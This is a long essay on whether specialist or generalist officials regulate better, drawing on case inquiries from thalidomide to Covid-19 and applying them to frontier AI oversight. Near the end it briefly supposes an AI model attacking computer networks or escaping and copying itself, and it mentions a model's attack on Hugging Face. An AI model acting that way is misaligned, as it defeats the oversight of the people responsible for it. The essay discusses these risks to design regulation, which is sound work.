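| Who chooses the director | Staff hired at will | Staff hired on merit |
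| --- | --- | --- |
| The governor alone | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| The governor with others | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| A department head | 6.5 | 7.7 |

Political appointees tended to forecast too much revenue, perhaps because extra revenue allows a governor to promise spending or tax cuts. Civil servants tended to forecast too little, because overestimating gets a forecaster into more trouble than underestimating. The biases partly cancelled out when an appointee and a civil servant were both involved.

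The strongest result in the table is that merit-hired staff reduced the forecast error by about 4.5 percentage points when the governor chose the director. The evidence that merit-hired staff do better under a political head is much weaker. Their forecast error was 5.9 under a governor's appointee and 7.7 under a department head's choice, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Department heads chose the director in only 6 per cent of the observations, so there were few cases to compare.

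The result also carries over imperfectly to regulation. Opposite biases can offset each other in a forecast, because one pushes it too high and the other too low. But a regulator that misses a dangerous AI model and wrongly delays a safe one has made two mistakes. A political head might usefully restrain staff who raise too many alarms, but might also dismiss a correct alarm. Hiring on merit is not the same as hiring for technical knowledge. It also protects staff from dismissal, which may have improved the forecasts by making it safer to give the governor bad news.

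Many US federal officials are losing their job protections, and a political head with staff who can be dismissed at will was the worst combination in the table. The evidence in Lewis's review from states that moved to at-will employment, such as Texas, Georgia and Florida, is less alarming. In several surveys there, most respondents said staff had become more responsive to politicians. No survey found a majority who thought performance had improved, but there was little sign that people had stopped speaking their minds. The surveys recorded opinions, and only after the change, so they are weaker evidence than the forecasts.

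### The revolving door

The main statistical case against specialists concerns the jobs they take after leaving government. An official who hopes to work for a company may be reluctant to upset it, especially if the company wants the official's skills.

The clearest evidence that officials favor prospective employers comes from patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Later patents cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. These examiners were qualified specialists, so technical knowledge did not prevent the leniency.

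In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who had worked on civil cases about misleading accounts. On the whole, the prospect of a private job seemed to make them enforce the law more aggressively, as if to show future employers their skill, though there was some evidence that it made those based in Washington more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues, who found state bank supervisors more lenient than federal ones, tested whether the hope of industry jobs explained the difference and found no support for it.

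Differences in what future employers want may explain the contrast. A law firm that defends companies wants lawyers who have won difficult cases, while a company has less reason to favour an examiner who rejects its patents. AI companies could reward either strictness or leniency. They hire people to find faults in their models, so an evaluator who discovers a serious one has shown a valuable skill. But they may resent an evaluator who recommends delaying a profitable release. On this reasoning, the revolving door would do less harm to detection than to judgement and action.

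Observers can also easily blame industry for leniency that had other causes. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no regulation. They think that most agencies suffer from some weak capture but that strong capture is rare. One study they discuss found that political appointees at the American mine-safety agency changed how it enforced the rules, beyond any influence from mining companies. Another examined the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil and was widely seen as captured. Voters and legislators had also pushed the agency to favour the industry and had given it aims that could conflict.

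The patent result is probably the most worrying for frontier AI, because examiners were lenient toward possible employers, and an AI evaluator has only a few possible employers. An agency could check for this by having a second evaluator repeat some of the tests done by colleagues who later leave for a company. The comparison would show whether the departing evaluators had consistently missed faults at their future employers.

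## Inquiries into warnings that regulators caught or missed

Investigators and historians have read files and questioned staff to learn how agencies handled individual warnings in cases involving a drug, an investment fraud, an airliner and a bank. In all four cases, someone saw a sign of trouble before the worst of the harm occurred.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Dozens of countries already allowed it, and doctors often gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It later turned out to cause severe defects in thousands of babies, many born with shortened arms or legs.

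The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. She was a pharmacologist and a physician, and had reviewed papers for the American Medical Association on new treatments, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that only seven full-time and four part-time staff reviewed all the new drug applications in the country.

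Kelsey recalled, in a passage quoted by The Independent, that a drug won approval automatically if the agency didn't object within 60 days, even if it had simply forgotten to. But if a reviewer told the company that its application was incomplete, the company had to submit it again, and the 60 days restarted. One reviewer could therefore keep a drug off the market for as long as she kept finding good reasons to call the application incomplete.

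Kelsey's first reason was that the evidence was poor, and she did not yet think the drug was dangerous. Merrell had relied on anecdotes where it needed clinical data, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. She showed the application to her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, who described one section as "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon apparently intended to impress chemically unsophisticated readers". A generalist official would have been such a reader. Her husband also noticed a claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, which is true of no other substance.

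In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken the drug for a long time and developed nerve damage in their hands and feet. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* recounts that Merrell had not mentioned this side effect and later said that it hadn't known of it. Kelsey asked for more information. She had learned while working on malaria drugs during the war that some of them cross the placenta, and she began to wonder what a drug that damaged adult nerves might do to a fetus.

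Merrell, which had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses, pressed hard for approval, and its representatives complained to Kelsey's superiors. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) reproduces her memo of 26 September 1961, which records that Merrell wanted an October deadline so that it could sell the drug by Christmas. She had told the company that she was worried about the drug's use in pregnancy. In November doctors abroad linked thalidomide to birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

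Oversight worked at all three steps. Kelsey noticed that the evidence was weak, judged it inadequate, and used a modest power to demand better evidence, though she did not discover the birth defects. Warsh (2018), following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, points out that she belonged to a team that applied new professional standards for vetting drugs, a fact that the story of one woman against a corporation usually omits. Her superiors also could have given in to the company but did not.

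Specialist review did not always stop dangerous drugs. Canada also examined new drugs before sale, and it approved thalidomide. Kelsey also lacked the authority to stop Merrell from giving the drug to doctors for trials while its application was pending. The company legally gave tablets to more than a thousand doctors, and some American children were born with defects as a result.

Her first objection is the part of the case that applies best to frontier AI. If the law requires a company to prove that its model is safe, a specialist can justify a delay by showing that the company's tests are weak.

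### The Madoff fraud

In December 2008, Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays existing investors with money from new ones. He had taken many billions of dollars. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had examined or investigated his investment business five times since 1992 without finding the fraud. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, then had his staff search about 3.7 million emails and interview 122 people to find out why.

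Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantive complaints to the SEC about Madoff. The most detailed came from Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst who sent versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the 2005 version, he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Madoff's returns were impossibly steady, and he reported trading more options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) than the market could have supplied. A hedge fund manager independently questioned the options trades in 2003. In 2004 SEC examiners came across emails in which another firm's staff reasoned step by step that Madoff must be misreporting his trades.

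The SEC had all the authority it needed. The experts Kotz hired said that the critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme is to check the trades with an independent third party, such as the Depository Trust Company, which keeps records of who holds which shares. In 1992 SEC staff wanted the company's records but got them from Madoff rather than from the company. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but never sent it because they decided the data would take too long to review. The data would have shown very little trading, because Madoff was not making the trades.

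Some third parties did answer. A financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades replied that his account had been inactive in the period in question. The official who received the reply did not follow up, and the examiners under him testified that he never showed it to them. In the investigation that followed Markopolos's 2005 complaint, the staff learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, and again did not follow up.

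The SEC's failure to detect Bernard Madoff's fraud was mainly one of judgement, because the agency had received signs of it many times, but a lack of expertise explains much of it. Experts reviewed two of the agency's examinations for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). They found that both teams lacked people who could recognise signs of fraud, and that the examiners did not understand how Madoff's firm was supposed to complete its trades. They recommended that half of the examination staff obtain an industry qualification within three years.

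At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz added that the examiners normally dealt with brokers and did not understand investment management. The teams looked mostly for front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price change. The committee's chairman complained that supervisors had told their staff to look only for the types of fraud they understood.

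The SEC's Boston office understood Markopolos's complaint and wanted an investigation. But Madoff was in New York, and the agency had been trying to stop its offices from hoarding cases, so Boston passed the complaint on. The head of the Boston office emailed his New York counterpart to stress its importance, and his staff later checked that somebody had taken it up. The New York staff lacked Boston's ability to judge the complaint, and they disbelieved it almost at once. They discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider and because he had mentioned a reward, although a reward was available only for front-running, which he thought unlikely.

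Several private firms with no legal power to demand records also looked at Madoff's business and declined to invest. Kotz took this as a sign of how much the SEC had missed. The comparison is a little unfair, because an investor can decline on suspicion while a regulator needs proof, and many sophisticated investors did give Madoff their money. But suspicion would have justified a phone call from the SEC to the Depository Trust Company.

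That call is also the best argument against blaming everything on missing expertise. A generalist would probably have caught Madoff by following a checklist whose first step was to confirm the trades with someone other than him. A good standard procedure can replace a lot of skill, as with the pressure test for steamboat boilers, though someone who knows the subject has to write it.

Supervisors made things worse by telling junior examiners who wanted to keep going that time was up and they should start the next examination. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time and didn't know it until he told them. A senior examiner reminded a junior one that Madoff was well connected and powerful, according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled*. Kotz found no evidence of corruption or of improper pressure from senior officials. He told senators that more staff would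 not help if they also did the wrong things.

The SEC's examinations helped the fraud because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors. One hedge fund professional told Kotz that he had read Markopolos's complaint but felt sure there was no Ponzi scheme, since the SEC would have checked. A government test that an AI company passes could mislead people in the same way if the testers are not skilled enough to find problems.

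### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the new airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a system that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down.

The FAA let Boeing employees do much of its approval work. These employees were specialists who knew the aircraft far better than any official did, but Boeing paid their salaries. A small FAA office oversaw them and also had to make its own findings on whatever the agency had not delegated.

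The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine what had gone wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces much of the problem to a change in the design of MCAS. Boeing first intended the system for certain high-speed turns, and that version was fairly benign. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not consistently update the safety analysis it had submitted. The FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the system.

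In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the Democratic majority published in 2020, criticises Boeing for not telling the FAA. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. The technical review noted signs of undue pressure on these employees and recommended that they be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

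Before the first crash, oversight failed at detection because the people with authority did not hear what the company's experts knew. The reviewers thought delegation, which most aviation authorities use, could be safe with enough oversight. But they concluded that the FAA may have had too few specialists on the project, and that some engineers in the oversight office had limited experience of its key technical aspects. The agency also had very few experts on how people interact with machines, which was the central issue in both accidents.

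After the first crash the FAA did have the necessary information. Within ten days it ordered airlines to give pilots revised instructions. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a change to the software, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Managers let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and a second one crashed three months later. The committee titled its discussion of this analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety". The managers had presumably judged that the new instructions made the risk acceptable for a short time, so it is hard to say whether they misjudged the risk or failed to act on it. In either case, a competent technical estimate was not enough to prevent the second crash.

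FAA specialists also argued that debris from a failing engine could cut the aircraft's rudder cables and that Boeing should protect them better. Their managers sided with Boeing. The dispute played no part in the crashes, but the committee treated it as part of a pattern in which managers overruled the agency's technical staff.

An AI company can likewise change a model after evaluators have tested it, for example by giving it new tools or weaker safeguards. Evaluators who see only the early version would be in the FAA's position. They need to hear about later changes and know enough to recognise which ones invalidate the earlier tests.

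### Silicon Valley Bank

A lack of expertise is a weaker explanation for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, because trained supervisors had found many of its faults. The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and it closed within two days.

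The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank with a Californian state agency, assigned staff who had not been involved in that supervision to review the bank's failure. They found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, which are formal demands for correction, when it failed. Supervisors could also lower the bank's ratings and take enforcement action if it did not improve. The Federal Reserve published the dates of each step, which show how slowly the supervisors used these powers.

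| Date | What supervisors did |
| --- | --- |
| February 2021 | The bank passed $100 billion in assets, and a new team with stricter standards began to take over |
| Mid-2021 | The old team again rated the bank satisfactory |
| November 2021 | The new team issued six findings on how the bank managed liquidity, its ability to pay out cash on demand |
| Late 2021 | The team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but decided to wait |
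| May 2022 | It found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | It issued the deficient rating |
| December 2022 | It warned senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
| March 2023 | The bank failed while an enforcement agreement was still in draft |

The new team waited in late 2021 because its predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and officials thought they lacked the support for such a quick reversal. Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one, though no written policy required this. In 2021 staff had told the bank to expect a separate enforcement agreement about its computer systems, but they dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

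The agreement still in draft when the bank failed needed input from the San Francisco Reserve Bank, two groups of staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, and the Californian agency. Supervisors also considered waiting for further examinations that might add to it. The reviewers wrote that individual supervisors "often identified core issues but then failed to take collective action". The Federal Reserve's inspector general had reported a similar problem in 2011, when a review of 35 failed banks found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not forced the banks to deal with them in time.

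The supervisors also did not fully appreciate the danger of the bank having such similar depositors and so many long-term bonds. They gave the bank their highest liquidity rating until 2021. Many of the earlier examiners came from a pool that mostly dealt with smaller banks. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) concluded that examiners should have looked much more closely at the risk from rising interest rates.

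A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that the supervisors had been quite assertive, but about processes and minor risks instead of the ones that destroyed the bank. The findings give him some support, since only seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest rates, while 13 concerned computer systems and data. On this view, the supervisors' priorities were a bigger problem than their timidity. Both probably contributed, since the liquidity findings came 16 months before the failure and an effective remedy might have helped even though the supervisors underrated the danger.

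Michael Barr, who oversaw the review, became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in July 2022, so the review's criticism of the lighter approach after 2018 fell mainly on his predecessor. But the findings also embarrassed his own staff, and the dates are not a matter of interpretation.

Better staffing might have helped. From 2016 to 2022 the assets of American banks grew by 37 per cent, while the number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell by 3 per cent. The team for Silicon Valley Bank asked for 20 people and had 15 at the end of 2022. But five more supervisors probably would not have finished the enforcement agreement sooner, because the delay came from the number of offices that had to agree.

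In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff she would cut the supervision and regulation division in Washington from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Banking Dive. She wanted most of the departures to be voluntary. She also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and described this change as "sharpening" supervision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025).

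Barr, who had remained on the board, objected that the cuts would make supervisors less able to act quickly and forcefully. He said building up the staff had taken nearly a decade, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). Bowman's instruction to focus on material risks addresses the complaint that supervisors spent their time on the wrong things, but it doesn't require a smaller staff. When a regional office lost its supervisors in 1983, the savings banks it oversaw took more risks. A voluntary scheme may also lose the people private banks most want to hire.

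### Where specialists made a difference

| Case | Sign | Who understood it | Who could act | Where oversight held or broke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thalidomide | Weak safety data, then nerve damage | An FDA pharmacologist and her colleagues | The same reviewer, by letter | Held at every step |
| Madoff | Impossibly steady returns and too many options | Outside analysts and the SEC's Boston office | Other SEC offices, whose staff did not understand his business | Broke at judgement |
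| 737 MAX | A pilot's slow response in a simulator, then a crash | Boeing staff, and later FAA analysts | FAA managers | Broke at detection before the first crash, and at judgement or action after it |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Poor liquidity management, withdrawals and losses on bonds | Trained supervisors, in part | Several offices jointly | Broke partly at judgement and mainly at action |

These cases suggest that specialists help most with detection and judgement. Agency staff who knew the subject and saw the evidence usually recognised that something was wrong. In New York, the agency had no such staff, and even a 30-point explanation persuaded no one. The ignition-switch case also fits this pattern.

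Regulators that had specialists did not always act on their warnings. Kelsey could act alone, and she was stopping a product that was not yet on sale. The bank's supervisors had to get several offices to agree and interfere with a profitable business that was already running. The FAA would have had to ground an aircraft that airlines were flying every day. However good its staff are, an AI regulator will probably find it easier to delay a model before release than to withdraw one that millions of people use.

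What happens when a regulator makes no decision also matters. Before 1962, an American drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object, so a slow or unsure reviewer would have allowed thalidomide onto the market. After the disaster, Congress required the FDA to approve each drug before sale, which kept a drug off the market while reviewers had doubts. When supervisors had doubts about Silicon Valley Bank, the bank carried on as before while they collected more evidence.

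### What inquiries leave out

Governments rarely investigate a regulator that did its job, which distorts the record of inquiries. Suppose specialists and generalists each face 100 dangerous faults, with the following invented results.

| | Specialists | Generalists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults they notice and understand | 95 | 55 |
| Faults they also act on in time | 90 | 50 |
| Disasters, each followed by an inquiry | 10 | 50 |
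| Inquiries that blame a failure to act | 5 (half) | 5 (one in ten) |

The specialists failed to act on 5 of the 95 faults they understood, and the generalists failed to act on 5 of 55. Someone who read only the inquiries would still conclude that specialists understand problems but are bad at acting on them, because the specialists rarely fail at anything else. The Silicon Valley Bank case therefore shows that trained staff can fail to act, but not that they do so more often than other officials would.

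Kelsey's caution about thalidomide is remembered because the drug caused a disaster in other countries. Without the children harmed in Europe, she would have been an obscure official who held up a popular sedative for more than a year, and Merrell's complaints about her might be the only surviving record. If an AI regulator persuades a company to correct a model before release, there will usually be no other country where the uncorrected model caused harm. There will also be no inquiry into safe products that a cautious reviewer delayed for no good reason, so the record omits the costs of expert caution as well as its benefits.

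Hindsight is the other difficulty. Kotz's investigators read the complaints about Madoff already knowing that they were true. The SEC received thousands of tips a year, but Kotz did not measure how many of the others looked equally alarming and proved wrong. The staff who reviewed Silicon Valley Bank acknowledged that they knew which facts had proved important, and that they had finished their review in under seven weeks.

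One partial check against hindsight is to look for people who recognised the warning sign before anyone knew the outcome. They include the Boston office in the case of Markopolos's complaint, the FAA's analysts between the two crashes, and the supervisors who wrote the December 2022 warning. Their views were recorded at the time, so hindsight cannot have created them, but it could still have affected which records the investigators chose to emphasise.

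An agency could collect better evidence by keeping a log of every warning it receives, including those it dismisses. Kotz proposed a similar system for the SEC, which would record whether staff acted on each complaint, why, and who decided. If an AI regulator kept such a log from the start and had a second reader recheck a random sample, it could compare how often specialists and generalists were right without waiting for a disaster.

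## Emergencies managed by generalist officials

The agencies in those inquiries watched an industry all year round. Defenders of generalist government claim that capable administrators can instead wait for a crisis to begin, then take charge and call in whatever experts they need. Three emergencies test this claim. American officials got through the year 2000 computer problem with little disruption but responded badly to Hurricane Katrina, and British ministers were slow to see the danger of Covid-19.

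### The year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might read "00" as 1900 and get ages, payments and expiry dates wrong. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to coordinate the repairs and chose John Koskinen to run it. Koskinen was a lawyer who had spent two decades managing troubled companies and three years as deputy director for management at the White House budget office.

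In the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998), Koskinen called the Year 2000 computer problem a management challenge, not a technological one. The correction was simple, but programmers had to make it throughout millions of lines of code and test every connection between systems. Koskinen attended monthly management meetings at the agencies that were furthest behind and pressed them to put other work aside. Programmers could see when other work conflicted with the repairs, but they could not ask Congress to move a deadline. Congress postponed parts of a tax reform because programming them would have competed with the repairs, and the agency that ran Medicare delayed changes that a budget law required.

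*Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes the rest of the effort. The council set up more than 25 working groups, which drew on over 250 outside organisations. Companies had been afraid that they would be sued if they shared what they knew, so Congress limited their liability. The share of critical systems that were ready in the 24 main departments and agencies rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent by December 1999. Koskinen doesn't deserve all the credit, since the budget office was demanding quarterly progress reports before his council existed. The budget office called the technicians the "heroes" of the effort. To keep enough of them, the government let agencies rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay and offer some employees bonuses of up to 25 per cent.

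Technicians had also noticed the problem long before the generalists did. By the time Koskinen took over, with nearly two years left, technicians had known about it for at least twenty years. Peter de Jager, a computer operator at IBM, told Columbia Engineering that when he raised it with his boss in 1978, the reply was that somebody would fix it by 2000. The Social Security Administration began its repairs in 1989, because it calculates benefits far ahead and its systems could not handle the new dates. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes a 1995 British survey in which 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 per cent of senior managers.

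He judged the likely extent of Y2K failures better than many specialists did. In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he recalled that many of the people who predicted disaster were programmers, who knew how often large computer projects fail. He had expected only scattered failures in the United States. Whether thousands of organisations finish a job on time depends partly on management, so a good manager may well predict the outcome better than a programmer.

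People still disagree about how much danger there was. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005), by an economist who had been sceptical at the time, argues that organisations wasted most of the money they spent on Y2K. Italy's official committee did not meet until February 1999, yet Italy had little trouble, and small businesses that did nothing mostly coped. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so serious failures should have started to appear then, but Quiggin found none. He thought organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then repaired them, except in a few systems that could never stop.

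Thomas replies that latecomers benefited from software tools and corrected products that others had already paid for. He also reports that Italy spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, while the United States spent $195. The number of lines is a rough measure of how computerised a country was. Italy's experience therefore suggests that a cheaper effort would have been enough, but not that countries could safely have done nothing.

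Waiting for faults to appear also works only if somebody notices them. A program used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate pregnant women's ages in January 2000, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. According to Thomas, the error was discovered when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the syndrome.

Neither side is neutral, since Thomas had led an international consultancy's year 2000 services, Koskinen was defending his own programme, and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen. No government carried out a serious evaluation afterwards. Writing in *Y2K* 25 years later, Quiggin thought the question would never be resolved. The historian Zachary Loeb told KSJD (2024) that people often remember a successful response to a crisis as a joke. That is true, but they would remember an unnecessary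 response the same way.

Better technical knowledge would have saved at least some of the money. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defends the spending but also reports that forecasters initially expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery to fail. Testing in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent. Until then, managers had good reason to overspend. As Quiggin points out, an official who recommended waiting would have received little credit for the savings and a lot of blame for any failure.

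The year 2000 effort shows that a generalist can direct a very large technical repair. It is poor evidence that a generalist can step in when a crisis begins, because Koskinen's job was to finish the repair before any crisis began. He knew the date and the remedy, and the agencies already employed people who could apply it. The budget office told the auditors that the fixed deadline made the problem much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing.

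### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina hit the coast of Louisiana and Mississippi on 29 August 2005. Flood defences failed, most of New Orleans flooded, and more than a thousand people died. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) led the federal response under Michael Brown, a lawyer who had worked for an association of horse breeders before he joined the agency in 2001.

Forecasters warned of a severe threat to New Orleans more than two days before the storm arrived, and officials had rehearsed their response to a similar hurricane the year before. Local, state and federal officials still failed to heed the warnings, according to Time's summary of the congressional investigation. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Brown's superior, did not declare an "incident of national significance" until the day after the storm hit.

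A dispute about the federal disaster plan shows how officials with a clear forecast could still fail to recognise an emergency. The plan's section on catastrophes let the federal government send help without waiting for states to ask. The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* records that the Department of Homeland Security thought this section applied only to disasters with little or no notice. Katrina had come with notice, so on this reading the government could not use its fastest procedure. The committee answered that the plan said only that a catastrophe *might* come without warning. It accepted that the agency had put supplies in place beforehand, to Louisiana's satisfaction, but found them clearly insufficient for a disaster of this size.

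The White House's review was less critical and avoided assigning blame. But according to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006), it too concluded that inexperienced managers and a lack of planning, discipline and leadership had contributed to vast federal failures. The managers also had less expertise to draw on than their predecessors. FEMA had lost a number of its top disaster specialists since 2002, and its national response teams were short of money for training exercises.

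The same agency had a much better reputation in the 1990s. After its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. James Lee Witt, who took over in 1993, sent staff and supplies towards a disaster before governors asked, and put more money into preventing damage, for instance by buying houses that flooded repeatedly. Witt had run a construction business and a county government, and then the emergency office of Arkansas, but he was not a scientist or engineer.

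Witt was therefore a generalist in most respects, but he had managed disasters before. That experience might explain the difference between him and Brown. Experience of the agency cannot, because Brown had spent more than four years at FEMA by the time of Katrina, while Witt was new to it when he started. But Witt never had to deal with the flooding of a whole city, and he reported directly to the president, whereas by 2005 FEMA was part of a new department mainly concerned with terrorism. Congress still concluded that experience mattered, and in 2006 it required future heads of FEMA to have both knowledge of emergency management and at least five years of executive experience.

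### Covid-19 in Britain

The first report of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, published in July 2024, covered preparedness. It blamed the government's narrow focus on influenza partly on groupthink. It found that ministers had not heard a broad enough range of scientific opinion or questioned enough of what they heard, and that their advisers had too little freedom to disagree and faced too little challenge from outside. The report recommended that "red teams" of people from outside the system test the government's plans and advice.

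The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises its findings on government decisions as "too little, too late". Lockdowns saved lives, but the inquiry found that they became inevitable only because the UK's four governments had failed to act sooner. All four had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat. Britain confirmed its first cases on 31 January 2020, but Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair the government's emergency committee until 2 March. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that by the time ministers first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one.

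One reason for the delay was that the centre of government relied on the health department's account of its own readiness, which nobody at the centre could check. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, assured the prime minister's office that his department could cope. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that the department was under severe pressure, and that its most senior civil servant failed to correct the false impression. The model of interested advice predicts this problem, since a department has much the same reason to exaggerate its readiness as a company has to exaggerate the safety of its product.

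The scientists were also partly wrong. Ministers received most of their scientific advice as the agreed view of one body, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). On 13 March its members agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would cause a second peak, which was an argument against attempting it. Three days later they thought infections might be doubling every five or six days, and a week after that they revised the figure to between three and five. The correction mattered because a week's delay multiplies infections by about 2.4 if they double every five and a half days, but by four if they double every three and a half.

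SAGE gave ministers a consensus view, so they had no open disagreement to ask about. The inquiry now wants SAGE to recruit experts openly, according to pslhub's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). Open recruitment should bring in more views, but ministers will still hear only the consensus unless SAGE also reports where its members disagree.

Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes*, by barristers who represented bereaved families, attributes 23,000 avoidable deaths to the delay. The figure comes from a model of what would have happened in England in the first wave if lockdown had begun a week earlier. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how much people would have changed their behaviour without an order, so the true number could be quite different. It is much more certain that an earlier response would have saved many lives.

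Once ministers recognised the danger, they took steps that no epidemiologist could have taken. They closed schools and, within days, announced that the state would pay most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them. They had to weigh deaths against lost education and income, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepts that there was often no right answer.

### How much warning the approach needs

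In all three cases, generalists were useful because they could give orders to many organisations at once and decide what other work to set aside. They were much worse at recognising that an emergency had begun.

| Emergency | Early warning | When leaders took charge | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 2000 | Social Security began repairs in 1989 | February 1998 | Nearly two years |
| Katrina | Forecasts more than two days before the storm | The day after it hit | None |
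| Covid-19 | First British cases on 31 January 2020 | Lockdown on 23 March | None, as the virus was already widespread |

An emergency intervention can prevent serious harm only if officials can recognise the first sign, agree on a response and carry it out before the harm occurs. Suppose officials need two days to realise that an AI model is attacking computer networks, one day to gather advice and agree on a response, and six hours to have the model switched off. They then need more than three days' warning. If the attack does its damage in twelve hours, a faster decision will not help unless someone also recognises the attack much sooner. These times are invented, but forecasters gave only about two days' notice of Hurricane Katrina, and officials who had a written plan and had held a rehearsal still did not act in time.

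Some dangers from AI would give officials enough time to consult experts and negotiate. They may have weeks if a company finds before release that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and tells the government. Their position would resemble Koskinen's, although they would lack his certainty about the remedy. Lack of authority need not be an obstacle either, since the US government restricted AI models in 2026.

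Other dangers would leave officials very little time. Thieves can copy a model's weights in hours. A model that escapes and copies itself could spread as fast as it finds computers to run on, so each hour of delay would leave officials with more copies to find. The OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face had no date announced in advance. The signs of danger may also be less obvious than a storm on a satellite picture. A report to a general emergency office, such as the one that receives AI incident reports in California, will help only if somebody there understands it.

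Governments can shorten some of these delays by rehearsing, agreeing which test results or incidents will trigger a response, and drafting the orders in advance. The dispute over the catastrophe plan suggests that officials may still argue about whether a trigger applies, so the people who interpret it need to know the subject. A government could also let its specialists order a pause of a few days on their own authority, and leave ministers to decide whether to extend it. The specialists would sometimes stop a harmless system, which would cost companies money. But a brief pause would give the generalists time to do what they are good at, and it is far easier to reverse than the theft of a model.

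## Britain and the European Union: specialists without powers, and powers with few specialists

Neither Britain nor the European Union lets its AI specialists order a pause on their own authority. Britain employs more than 100 technical staff who study and test frontier AI, but they cannot compel a company to do anything. The EU can demand documents, test models, restrict them and fine their developers, but when it gained these powers in August 2026, its AI safety unit had only about 40 people. Both deal with largely the same companies, which allows a rough comparison of expertise and legal power.

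### Britain's AI Security Institute

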